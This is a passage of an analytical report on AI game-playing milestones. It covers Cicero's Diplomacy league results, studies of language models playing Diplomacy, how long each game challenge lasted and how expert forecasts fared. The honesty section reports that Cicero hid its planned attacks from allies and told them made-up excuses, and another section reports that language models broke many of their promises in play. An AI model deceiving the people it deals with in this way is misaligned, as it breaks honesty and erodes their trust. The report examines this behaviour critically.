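Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy against 82 people, sending 5,277 messages over 72 hours. Its opponents could not see each other's usernames and did not know that one player was a program. The website had a general notice about AI research, and the team told everyone after the experiment. The team kept Cicero's identity secret partly because people in an earlier experiment without messaging had tried to find the program so they could attack it. During the 40 games, nobody wrote a message suggesting that they had recognised Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game.

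Each game stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908. Unless somebody had won outright, players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. If five survivors held 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 centres, the leader would get 52% of the points (144/278) and the player with 3 centres would get 3%.

Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. Describing this as "more than double the average human score" is accurate but slightly flattering, because the scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's gains lowered its opponents' average. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

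Luck is an unlikely explanation for this. The weakened version of Cicero that averaged 25.8% in simulation had a reported error of 1.5 percentage points over 280 games. If that is a standard error, the standard deviation of a single game is

1.5 × √280 ≈ 25 percentage points

and the standard error over 40 games is 25/√40, or about 4 points. Cicero finished 11.5 points above an equal share, nearly three standard errors. Games against people may vary more or less than simulated ones, so this is only a rough check.

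The claim that Cicero ranked in the top 10% covers only participants who played more than one game, a condition Meta AI repeats in a footnote on its website. The table shows how the ranking changes with the minimum number of games, using the individual scores that Brown and colleagues published.

| Minimum games | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th |
| 2 | 46 | 4th |
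| 5 | 19 | 2nd |

The condition is reasonable, because six of the nine people ranked above Cicero in the full list had played only once and may just have had a good game. It also makes little difference, since Cicero would have been in the top 12% without it instead of the top 9%. The one regular player who did better averaged 35% over 11 games. That lead is only slightly larger than its standard error, which makes it too small to show which of the two was stronger.

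The strength of the league limits the claim much more. Of the 82 people, 37 played a single game and 14 had an average score of zero, so the average opponent probably wasn't an expert. The results put Cicero well above a typical league player and near the top of the regulars, but they don't show how it would do against champions. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament in the league, but only six of the 21 participants played at least five games, and the ranking used each player's best three results, which favoured people who played often.

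The league's five-minute negotiation turns probably helped Cicero as well. A person had to divide that time among six conversations, while Cicero used a separate machine for each one and usually needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also kept people from noticing Cicero's mistakes, and expect formats with longer turns, where people negotiate in more detail, to be harder.

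### Strong tactics, weaker persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero won at Diplomacy mainly by moving its units well and had not mastered the negotiation that people admire the game for.

In the first experiment, copies of Cicero played each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary English, statements about moves only, or random lines from old games. The best kind of message was worth 0.2 supply centres more than random lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more centres.

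They then organised 24 games with players recruited from Diplomacy forums, using ten-minute turns. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it and the human players had been equally skilled. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins about once in a hundred such series, so Cicero was very probably the better player, though by less than 20 out of 24 suggests.

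This time the players were told that there was a program in the game. They recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could count how often a message changed somebody's plans. They also used software to detect when a player promised one move and made another.

| From and to | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
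| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. They also took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's, although Cicero broke its commitments less often. The figures for commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real.

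Cicero's defenders can point out that Diplomacy awards no points for persuasion, so a program could play at human level, as Bakhtin and colleagues claimed Cicero did, without being persuasive. The games among copies are also poor evidence about how talking affects people, since Brown and colleagues had found that talking more to a copy of Cicero made hardly any difference. The players in the 24 games knew about the program and became fairly good at spotting it. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people, so distrust of machines may explain some of its difficulty in persuading them.

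Data from the original league support both sides. Cicero completed an average of 2.6 supported moves per game, counting both its own moves that another player supported and other players' moves that it supported. Talking helped, since the orders it had planned before any conversation would have produced only 2.1. But its human opponents averaged 3.5. Cicero therefore cooperated less effectively than people did, even among players who took it for a person, and made up the difference with better tactics.

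### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. According to Zijlstra, good players lie sparingly because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust them again.

In their survey *AI Deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues disputed Meta's account. They described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea and then promised to protect England there. They concluded that Cicero had planned its deception and that Meta's efforts to make it honest had failed.

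Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Cicero is designed to base each message on the orders it plans at that moment, but it doesn't have to keep to that plan. It recalculates after every message, and if betraying an ally then looks better, it can change its orders without telling the ally. It can therefore break a promise that was sincere when it was made.

Zijlstra explains that once Cicero had decided to attack somebody, it generated honest messages about the attack, but the filter that protects its plans rejected them all, so the victim heard nothing. After making a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero often opened the next turn by apologising and falsely claiming that it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not repeat it with the same player. Cicero had probably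 picked it up from human games, where people often use it after a silence. Intents cover only moves, so the system had no direct check on whether such a statement was true.

Cicero was probably more honest than its opponents about its next move. Meta designed it to be, and it broke commitments less often than they did. However, it also hid its attacks and invented excuses, so "largely honest" is too generous. Human players do both all the time, and the rules of Diplomacy allow it, but Meta had claimed that Cicero reached human level without relying on dishonesty.

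### Language models at Diplomacy

Cicero's language model was small and trained for a single game. General-purpose models can now play full-press Diplomacy without special training, though researchers have mostly tested them against other programs.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, described the board in text and had each language model play France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2 on a scale that combines years survived, supply centres and early wins, but the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 40.6, which was within the margin of error. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, a mistake that practised human players rarely make.

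The four models that Duffy and colleagues examined more closely also broke 35% to 51% of their promises. They most often broke promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, around 60% to 78% of the time. Another language model judged whether each promise had been kept, and some may have been broken through incompetence rather than betrayal. Instructions made a big difference to how often a model won. When the prompt told Devstral-Small to play aggressively and stop leaving its units idle, it won nine games out of ten instead of three.

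Negotiation can make a strong model play worse. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 finished with far fewer supply centres when the players could talk. After a betrayal, most of the models kept to simple patterns of communication, whereas a skilled human negotiator would have adapted. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models negotiate differently from people, and that further training on human messages brings them closer. In the human games it studied, players who more often discussed specific moves tended to gain more centres, but the correlation was only 0.24, and successful players may simply have more to discuss.

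Other researchers have trained language models specifically for Diplomacy. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, report that their model outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. Their method chooses orders, so the result is little evidence of skill at negotiation. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open model Qwen3-235B on full-press Diplomacy, rewarding it for gaining centres and, to a small extent, for sending messages. It improved in one of two training runs. They mainly studied how its behaviour changed; for example, it adopted the persona of Napoleon. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant set in ancient China, but only against each other.

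No system is known to have beaten the best human players at full-press Diplomacy. *AI Finds A Way* calls both Cicero and Diplodocus superhuman but offers no new matches as evidence. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who write that Cicero won even against top players, come closest to showing this, but their main results pool all participants, in games where copies of Cicero held most of the seats. A convincing test would put one program at a table with six leading players, allow enough time for proper negotiation, and repeat the game often enough for the players to learn the program's habits.

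## How long each challenge lasted

How long a challenge lasted depends on its start and finish dates, and both are open to argument. The start could be the first scholarly call to work on a game, the first serious program for it, or the date a laboratory committed itself to it. The finish could be the first celebrated success, which is the date people remember, or the point when programs became reliably better than the best human players and stayed so.

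The table gives the length of each challenge in years. A plus sign means that no program was known to have met the standard by December 2026.

| Game and finish | From first scholarly call | From first serious program | From a laboratory's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, first success | 1997 − 1950 = 47 | 1997 − 1957 = 40 | 1997 − 1989 = 8 |
| Chess, lasting superiority | 2006 − 1950 = 56 | 2006 − 1957 = 49 | 2006 − 1989 = 17 |
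| Go, first success | No clear date | 2016 − 1968 = 48 | 2016 − 2016 = 0 |
| Go, lasting superiority | No clear date | 2017 − 1968 = 49 | 2017 − 2016 = 1 |
| Two-player limit poker, first success | 2008 − 2002 = 6 | 2008 − 1995 = 13 | 2008 − 2007 = 1 |
| Two-player limit poker, lasting superiority | 2015 − 2002 = 13 | 2015 − 1995 = 20 | 2015 − 2007 = 8 |
| Two-player no-limit poker, both finishes | 2017 − 2002 = 15 | 2017 − 2007 = 10 | 2017 − 2015 = 2 |
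| StarCraft, first success | 2019 − 2003 = 16 | 2019 − 2010 = 9 | 2019 − 2016 = 3 |
| StarCraft, lasting superiority | 2026 − 2003 = 23+ | 2026 − 2010 = 16+ | 2026 − 2016 = 10+ |
| Dota 2, first success | 2019 − 2015 = 4 | 2019 − 2017 = 2 | 2019 − 2017 = 2 |
| Dota 2, lasting superiority | 2026 − 2015 = 11+ | 2026 − 2017 = 9+ | 2026 − 2017 = 9+ |
| Diplomacy, first success | 2022 − 2019 = 3 | 2022 − 1988 = 34 | No public commitment |
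| Diplomacy, lasting superiority | 2026 − 2019 = 7+ | 2026 − 1988 = 38+ | No public commitment |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. The 2002 call for world-class poker concerned a full table, and the closest success is Pluribus's at six-player no-limit in 2019, 17 years later. The Dota 2 call was for its whole genre, and the Diplomacy call was for the game without messages. The date for the first Go program is approximate. Counting Findler's draw poker programs of the 1970s as serious attempts would add about 20 years to the figure for poker.

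A laboratory's commitment also means different things in different games. For chess it is IBM's hiring of two of Deep Thought's builders, and for StarCraft II and Dota 2 it is a public announcement. University researchers built the leading two-player poker programs, so the table uses their first public matches against professionals, in 2007 and 2015. This start date is misleading for Go, because DeepMind revealed AlphaGo on 27 January 2016, when the program had already beaten Fan Hui. The match against Lee Sedol ended on 15 March, so Go held out for 48 days by that count.

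StarCraft II is counted as finished in 2019, when AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. AlphaStar beat MaNa in December 2018, but that win relied on advantages that no human has. The finish for Dota 2 is a win in a version of the game limited to 17 heroes, and the finish for Diplomacy is good play in an online league, without a win over champions.

### Changing only the start date

StarCraft can fairly be said to have lasted 16 years as a research problem, from Buro's call in 2003 to AlphaStar's rise to Grandmaster in 2019. Academics spent the first 13 of those years on contests and on programs that still lost to ordinary amateurs. DeepMind, a rich laboratory, then took just under three years from its November 2016 announcement with Blizzard.

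The figure for chess also shrinks if the count starts later. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, but only eight years after 1989, when IBM hired two people whose earlier machine had already beaten a grandmaster.

Chess took about three times as long as StarCraft when both are counted from the same kind of event. It took 47 years against 16 from the scholarly calls (Shannon's paper and Buro's call), and 8 against 3 from the laboratory events (IBM's hiring and DeepMind's announcement). If the two kinds are mixed, the ratio depends on which events are paired. Chess lasted about 16 times as long as StarCraft if chess is counted from Shannon's paper and StarCraft from DeepMind's announcement, but half as long if chess is counted from IBM's hiring and StarCraft from Buro's call.

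### From beginner to top player

AI Impacts measures how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human players, which avoids the question of who declared what. For chess, it gets about 49 years, from Bernstein's program of 1957 to 2006. Its one-line summaries of other results give over 30 years for Go, over 30 for draughts (checkers) and about 20 for StarCraft (AI Impacts, 2020).

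An advantage of this measure is that a laboratory cannot choose when programs first became as good as a beginner, as it can with the date it announces a project. Its weakness is that the range must end at the same skill level for every game, and for StarCraft it does not.

In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) measures from 1998, when the game came out, to 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa chose 1998 based on an impression, from private discussion with people who write StarCraft programs, that a program could have beaten a recent learner without cheating from the start. Korzekwa gives the duration as about 21 years, though the two dates are 20 years apart.

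Beating one professional does not mean a machine has reached the top of the human range. Korzekwa concedes that the win does not show AlphaStar was the stronger player in general, and calls its level "high professional" in the summary. But the table of results labels the same period "Beginner to superhuman", and anyone comparing it with the chess figure will read it that way. AI Impacts ended the chess period nine years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, based on ratings. The StarCraft figure also starts with the original game and ends with its sequel.

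The effect of this inconsistency is easy to work out. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, so if a win over one strong professional is enough, chess took

1988 − 1957 = 31 years

against 20 for StarCraft. If instead both games need a program that is better than every human, chess took 49 years and StarCraft has lasted

2026 − 1998 = 28 years so far

StarCraft may have been much the quicker of the two, but AI Impacts' figures of 49 and 21 do not establish that.

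### When superiority lasts

The year 2006 is a better end date for chess than 1997, though the machines' lead was still small. According to AI Impacts, the program Rybka 1.2 then had a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. A lead of 51 points means an expected score of only 57%, and the computer and human rating scales may differ by a few dozen points. By July 2020 the lead was too large for such a difference to matter. The best program was rated 3558, or 676 points above the highest rating any human had reached, which means an expected score of 98%.

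Go appears to have an even clearer finish, in 2017, though a human victory in 2026 seemed to reopen the question. A version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, now the top-ranked player, won a three-game series in Seoul against KataGo, a free program that many professionals train with. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo.

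The terms heavily favored Shin. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he received two handicap stones, worth a lead of about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

Shin had hoped to win all three games but, after losing the first heavily, thought even one win would be hard. In the second, Shin chose a long standard opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4½ points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called this the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. Shin then won the deciding game by 11½ points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

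Since the head start was 17 points, these margins suggest that KataGo made up about 12½ points in the second game and 5½ in the third. The calculation is rough, because players who are ahead will give up points to stay safe. But KataGo gave the best human player a head start and gained ground even in the two games out of three that it lost. Humans have not overtaken it, so the series doesn't change the date of 2017.

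*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounded the group and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers judged much stronger than any human. It was otherwise so weak that a novice on the research team beat it.

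People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. *Human games*, the team's list of results, shows that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose.

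KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding positions of this kind to its training. That stopped the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of its games against a strong setting of KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, July 2023) reported that nobody had yet fixed the weakness.

KataGo has an enormous lead over the best human players in normal competition, so the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes too far if "superhuman" refers to that kind of play. The post is right under a stricter standard, which requires a program to also withstand people who have studied it and are looking for tricks. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five would probably have failed that test. Anyone who counts this against them has to apply the same standard to Go, and the Go challenge would then have remained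 unmet at least until 2023, 55 years after the first Go program.

### Did the later games fall faster than chess?

The claim holds only if the games have comparable start dates and finishes, and if nobody chose them because machines had already succeeded.

With matching start dates the claim does well. Whichever start date one uses, poker, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy all reached their first success sooner than chess did. Counting the two forms of poker separately, the later games took an average of

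(6 + 15 + 16 + 4 + 3) / 5 = 8.8 years

from the scholarly call, compared with 47 for chess. From the first serious program the average is 13.6 years against 40, and from a laboratory's commitment it is 2 against 8.

The finishes are much less alike. Deep Blue beat the world champion at the full game under tournament conditions. AlphaStar ranked below dozens of Europeans, OpenAI Five played with about a seventh of the heroes, and most of Cicero's opponents were not experts. One remedy is to end the count for chess at Deep Thought's win over Larsen in 1988, a lenient standard because it was a single game. Chess then took 38 years from Shannon's paper, still more than twice as long as StarCraft took from Buro's call. From the first serious program, it took 31 years, less than Diplomacy's 34. The laboratory's commitment no longer works as a start date, because Deep Thought beat Larsen the year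 before IBM hired its builders.

The other remedy is to hold the later games to the standard of lasting superiority. Counting from the 2002 call, two-player limit poker met it after 13 years and no-limit after 15. StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy have not met it, so their durations are what statisticians call censored, meaning that only a minimum is known.

There are two tempting ways to handle censored durations, and both are wrong. Leaving the three games out gives an average of 14 years, but that average covers only poker. Keeping them in with their easier finishes gives

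(13 + 15 + 16 + 4 + 3) / 5 = 10.2 years

which mixes two standards. The honest calculation uses the time elapsed so far:

(13 + 15 + 23 + 11 + 7) / 5 = 13.8 years

This figure is a minimum, and it rises by 0.6 years for each year that all three games stay unfinished. The minimum is 18.6 years counted from the first serious program and, with Diplomacy excluded, just over 7 years counted from a laboratory's commitment.

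Even so, the later games are a long way from matching chess. For their average to reach the 56 years that chess took from Shannon's paper to 2006, the three unfinished games would have to last an average of

(5 × 56 − 13 − 15) / 3 = 84 years

The margin is smaller if the durations are counted from when a laboratory committed to each game. StarCraft and Dota 2 would then need to last an average of 29 years, until about 2045, to match the 17 for chess. Neither seems likely to last that long, but that is a forecast, not a record of how fast they fell. The unfinished durations are also poor evidence of difficulty. DeepMind considered StarCraft II complete in 2019 and OpenAI retired its Dota 2 program the same year, so hardly anybody has been trying to finish either challenge for much of the time since.

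The claim is weakest in its choice of games. StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy are on the list because a laboratory reported a success at each. Buro's 2003 call also mentioned Warcraft and Age of Empires, which nobody includes in these comparisons. League of Legends is a closer case, because it belongs to the same genre as Dota 2 and is just as much a professional sport. Silva and Chaimowicz presented a program for it in 2015, and no program is known to have beaten its professionals since. Including it would add a challenge that has lasted 11 years so far, even by the easier standard.

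Selection distorts the laboratory figures most. OpenAI looked through a number of popular games before it chose Dota 2, and it announced its five-against-five goal only after its first success. A company that quietly gives up on a game leaves no public start date, so the average of two years from commitment to first success describes only projects that worked. Selection affects the scholarly calls less, because Buro could not have known in 2003 which games machines would win. Chess is not an unusually slow game to compare them with, since Go and draughts each took over 30 years to cross the human range. A fairer test would follow every game that researchers had named by some fixed date, such as the nine that Laird and van Lent listed in 2000, including any that no laboratory ever tried.

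## How long experts had expected the games to last

A game can fall to machines sooner than chess did and still take longer than people expected. In 1957, Simon and Newell forecast that machines would win at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Go fell about 80 years sooner than Piet Hut had suggested in 1997. Only forecasts made before the later games fell can show whether those results were a surprise.

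Few early forecasts exist, and they erred in both directions. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer doubted that they would ever solve full-scale poker, but researchers essentially solved its smallest competitive form 18 years later. In 2004 Buro and Furtak saw a good chance of a strong program for real-time strategy games within a couple of years, but it took 15. The first systematic forecasts date from 2016.

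### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 replied. The poker program Claudico had already lost to professionals, but DeepMind did not announce its StarCraft II project until four months after the survey ended.

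The survey covered 32 tasks, and each person received four of them at random. The poker task, which 37 people answered, was to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", the game's best-known series of tournaments. The StarCraft task, which 24 people answered, was to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". None of the tasks involved Dota 2 or Diplomacy.

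Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers. For the last row, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves from both groups and found where the average reached 50%.

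| Answer | Poker | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 | 2 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 3 | 5 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 5.5 | 10 |
| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 70% |
| Chance within 20 years | 90% | 90% |
| Both groups pooled: years until a 50% chance | 3.6 | 6 |

The two groups should have given consistent forecasts, but they didn't. The first was 90% confident that machines would win at poker within five and a half years, while the second was only 70% confident that they would within ten. People who are given fixed dates tend to make later forecasts, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. The effect can be large. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away under one form of the question and 34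 years away under the other.

### Poker arrived on time or somewhat early

Pluribus appeared in July 2019, about three years after the survey. That matched the first group's median forecast and was half a year earlier than the pooled median. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) pooled the same answers by a method that gives less weight to outliers and got a date of mid-2021, which would make Pluribus two years early.

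The date for poker looks even earlier under the definition of feasible. If Brown and Sandholm had a working program in July 2019, the task was probably feasible by about July 2018, one to three years ahead of the forecasts.

Pluribus never entered the World Series. In the games it played, everyone started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas tournament players carry their chips from hand to hand and drop out when they have none left. But the question only required play good enough to win, and luck matters so much in a single tournament that a player can win without being the best in the world. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that three judges all accepted that Pluribus met the standard.

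Alexander also gives a reason not to be too impressed by the 2016 forecast. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. The new median date for poker was 2027, although Pluribus had already reached that milestone three years before the survey.

A question about something that has already happened may confuse people, so Alexander looked at five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the second survey. The respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. If so, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky with poker. They were experts in machine learning, and most probably did not follow poker research.

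### Was the StarCraft forecast right?

The pooled forecast for StarCraft II was mid-2022. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in 2019, but it received lists of units instead of video, and its results did not show that it could beat the best players half the time. The StarCraft researcher David Churchill told Smithsonian Magazine that AlphaStar had beaten "low-tier professional human players", whom he compared to bench players on an NBA team.

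Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, at first counted the StarCraft milestone as met. Scott Alexander, who was scoring the same survey, objected that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, and said he knew of no progress since. Levermore replied that "the best human players" could mean professionals in general, but agreed that it more naturally meant the very best. AlphaStar's matches against Serral, the 2018 world champion, did not settle the matter because he had played under poor conditions. Levermore changed the verdict to unmet in March 2023.

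Another reader thought the question could go either way, because DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed and the survey question set no such limit. The version that beat MaNa already had a speed limit, though a poorly chosen one, so a program without any limit might well beat anybody. A laboratory could also train a separate network to turn the screen image into the lists that AlphaStar needed. Korzekwa had heard something similar in 2019 from people who knew more about machine learning, and concluded that playing from video was not out of reach.

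This is a reasonable argument, since the survey asked what a laboratory could do, whether or not one had done it. But it depends on a program that nobody has built. Removing the speed limit made AlphaStar weaker in DeepMind's tests, and even a very fast program can lose to a champion who finds an obvious weakness in it.

### What the Brier score measures

Levermore gave the experts an overall Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

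The experts did slightly better than that. They would have done worse if all their forecasts had been one and a half times as long (0.26) or shorter by the same factor (0.29), so they had no strong general tendency to expect progress too early or too late. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by early 2023, and ten were.

These results reveal very little about the games, however. Levermore used only the 10%, 50% and 90% answers and took the last one whose date had passed. For StarCraft that was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether the task was met or not:

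(1 − 0.5)² = (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25

The argument over AlphaStar therefore did not change the total. Levermore's original score of 0.19 rose to 0.21 because of a second correction on the same day, to a task about explaining a program's moves in a game. Levermore had first marked this task as unmet and then accepted it as met, and the experts had given it only a 10% chance.

Levermore also left out the group that had received fixed dates, since none of those dates had arrived; the first came in mid-2026. The group had given each game a 70% chance within ten years, so poker scores 0.09 and StarCraft, if it counts as unmet, 0.49. The average of 0.29 is slightly worse than answering 50% for both. Two questions are too few to judge anyone by. A program that meets the StarCraft standard may also have been feasible for years without anyone building it.

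### Forecasts made after a laboratory had announced its plans

Individual forecasts about StarCraft mostly concerned an easier goal, beating one professional. In early 2017 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2018 (Brundage 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*). AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018, less than three weeks before that deadline, though the result wasn't public until January. The timing fits his forecast, but a single 50% forecast can't be right or wrong. Brundage was too optimistic about a smaller step, giving a 60% chance that one of the top three programs in the 2017 StarCraft contest would use deep learning. The best such program came fourth.

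On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, 258 people forecast when a program would impressively defeat a StarCraft II professional. Their median date, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, was 8 August 2019, about six and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. They had put roughly a one-in-four chance on a date before the end of January, so the news was not a great surprise.

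Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group about AlphaStar in early 2019 and got 20 usable answers. Eight people had expected a program of that standard around then, seven later and one sooner, while four had no expectation. In an average that gave more weight to people who knew more about StarCraft and AI, AlphaStar came nine months earlier than expected. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and far from random, people were recalling their expectations after the event, and Korzekwa admits that the questions were loosely worded.

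The same people were too optimistic about what would come next. Their median forecast was that it would take two years to build a program that saw only the screen, played at human speed and was clearly better than the best humans. Nearly eight years later, no such program is known.

All these people made or recalled their forecasts after DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016. Korzekwa thinks that before hearing about the project, some respondents had probably expected the game to last longer. Such forecasts are partly guesses about how confident the laboratory is, so they are a poor measure of how hard the game looked before the announcement.

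In February 2019, Alex Irpan thought it slightly more likely than not that AlphaStar, with limits on its speed, would be able to beat any professional within a year. When Blizzard announced the ladder test in July, Irpan expected the program to beat everyone. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, called this "decidedly wrong". DeepMind had usually gone public only when it was very sure of a result, so Irpan had taken the announcement to mean that the outcome was settled. The company apparently meant only that the program was worth testing.

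Forecasters made much the same mistake with Dota 2. On the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, 48 people put the chance of success at The International at 89%. OpenAI Five lost both its games there in August 2018, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.79. OpenAI had introduced the program under that name only in June, so the forecasters already knew that the company planned to play top professionals. According to PC Gamer, some people had expected a win because of the program's success earlier in August.

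OpenAI Five beat OG the following April, eight months later than the Metaculus forecasters had expected. At least one observer had expected the win by then. Irpan (2019) had thought that OG would have a chance only if the rules were radically different from those at The International, and they weren't. The result may still have surprised people who had not followed the project.

### Diplomacy and the case for surprise

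Diplomacy is the best candidate for a game that fell earlier than informed people expected, though the evidence comes from one person. In August 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario in which programs improved gradually at Diplomacy for years and matched human experts in 2025. After Meta presented Cicero in November 2022, Kokotajlo conceded that progress had been somewhat faster than he had expected, particularly in Diplomacy.

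Meta had not publicly committed to the full game in 2021, so this forecast was less likely to have been influenced by a laboratory's publicity than the ones for StarCraft and Dota 2. It was still an informed forecast, since several of Cicero's developers had already published a strong program for the version without messages. Cicero also met a lower standard than the scenario described. It did well against the mixed field of an online league, while Kokotajlo had written about experts, so the true gap may be smaller than three years.

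"Faster than expected" is therefore a much weaker claim than "faster than chess". Machines probably did succeed sooner than expected at Diplomacy and, by a year or two, at poker. They were a few months early at StarCraft II if beating one professional is enough, but the harder goal in the 2016 survey is still unmet four years after its forecast date. Forecasters who had followed OpenAI's plans expected Dota 2 to take less time than it did.

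## Why the later games took less time than chess

The later games took an average of 8.8 years to go from the first scholarly call to the first success, while chess took 47. Part of the difference is that the later games had endpoints that were easier to reach. The rest could be due to cheaper computing, methods that researchers could borrow from earlier games, teams and money from large laboratories, and the data and program interfaces that the games' owners provided.

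A cause can explain the difference only if the program that won the later game needed it and chess programs had less of it. AlphaStar may have needed a rich company's backing, for example, but Deep Blue had IBM's, so such backing doesn't explain why StarCraft II took less time.

### Cheaper computing

If each game takes a certain amount of computing to beat, and computing keeps getting cheaper, then the year in which machines beat a game depends mainly on how much computing it takes. The later someone declares the challenge, the shorter the wait. Shannon wrote about chess in 1950, when there were hardly any computers, while Buro called for research on real-time strategy games in 2003, after hardware had improved for half a century.

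Cepheus, which took about 900 processor-years to solve two-player limit poker in 2014, allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. If processor speed doubles every *d* years, one processor from 2014 does the work of 2<sup>17/*d*</sup> processors from 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win. ASCI Red, the fastest computer in the world at the end of 1997, had 9,152 processors, according to TOP500's *ASCI Red*. The table shows how long the Cepheus computation would have taken on it.

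| Assumed doubling time | Speed-up, 1997 to 2014 | Processor-years in 1997 | Years on ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2,580 | 2.3 million | 254 |
| 2 years | 362 | 326,000 | 36 |
| 2.5 years | 111 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 3 years | 51 | 46,000 | 5 |

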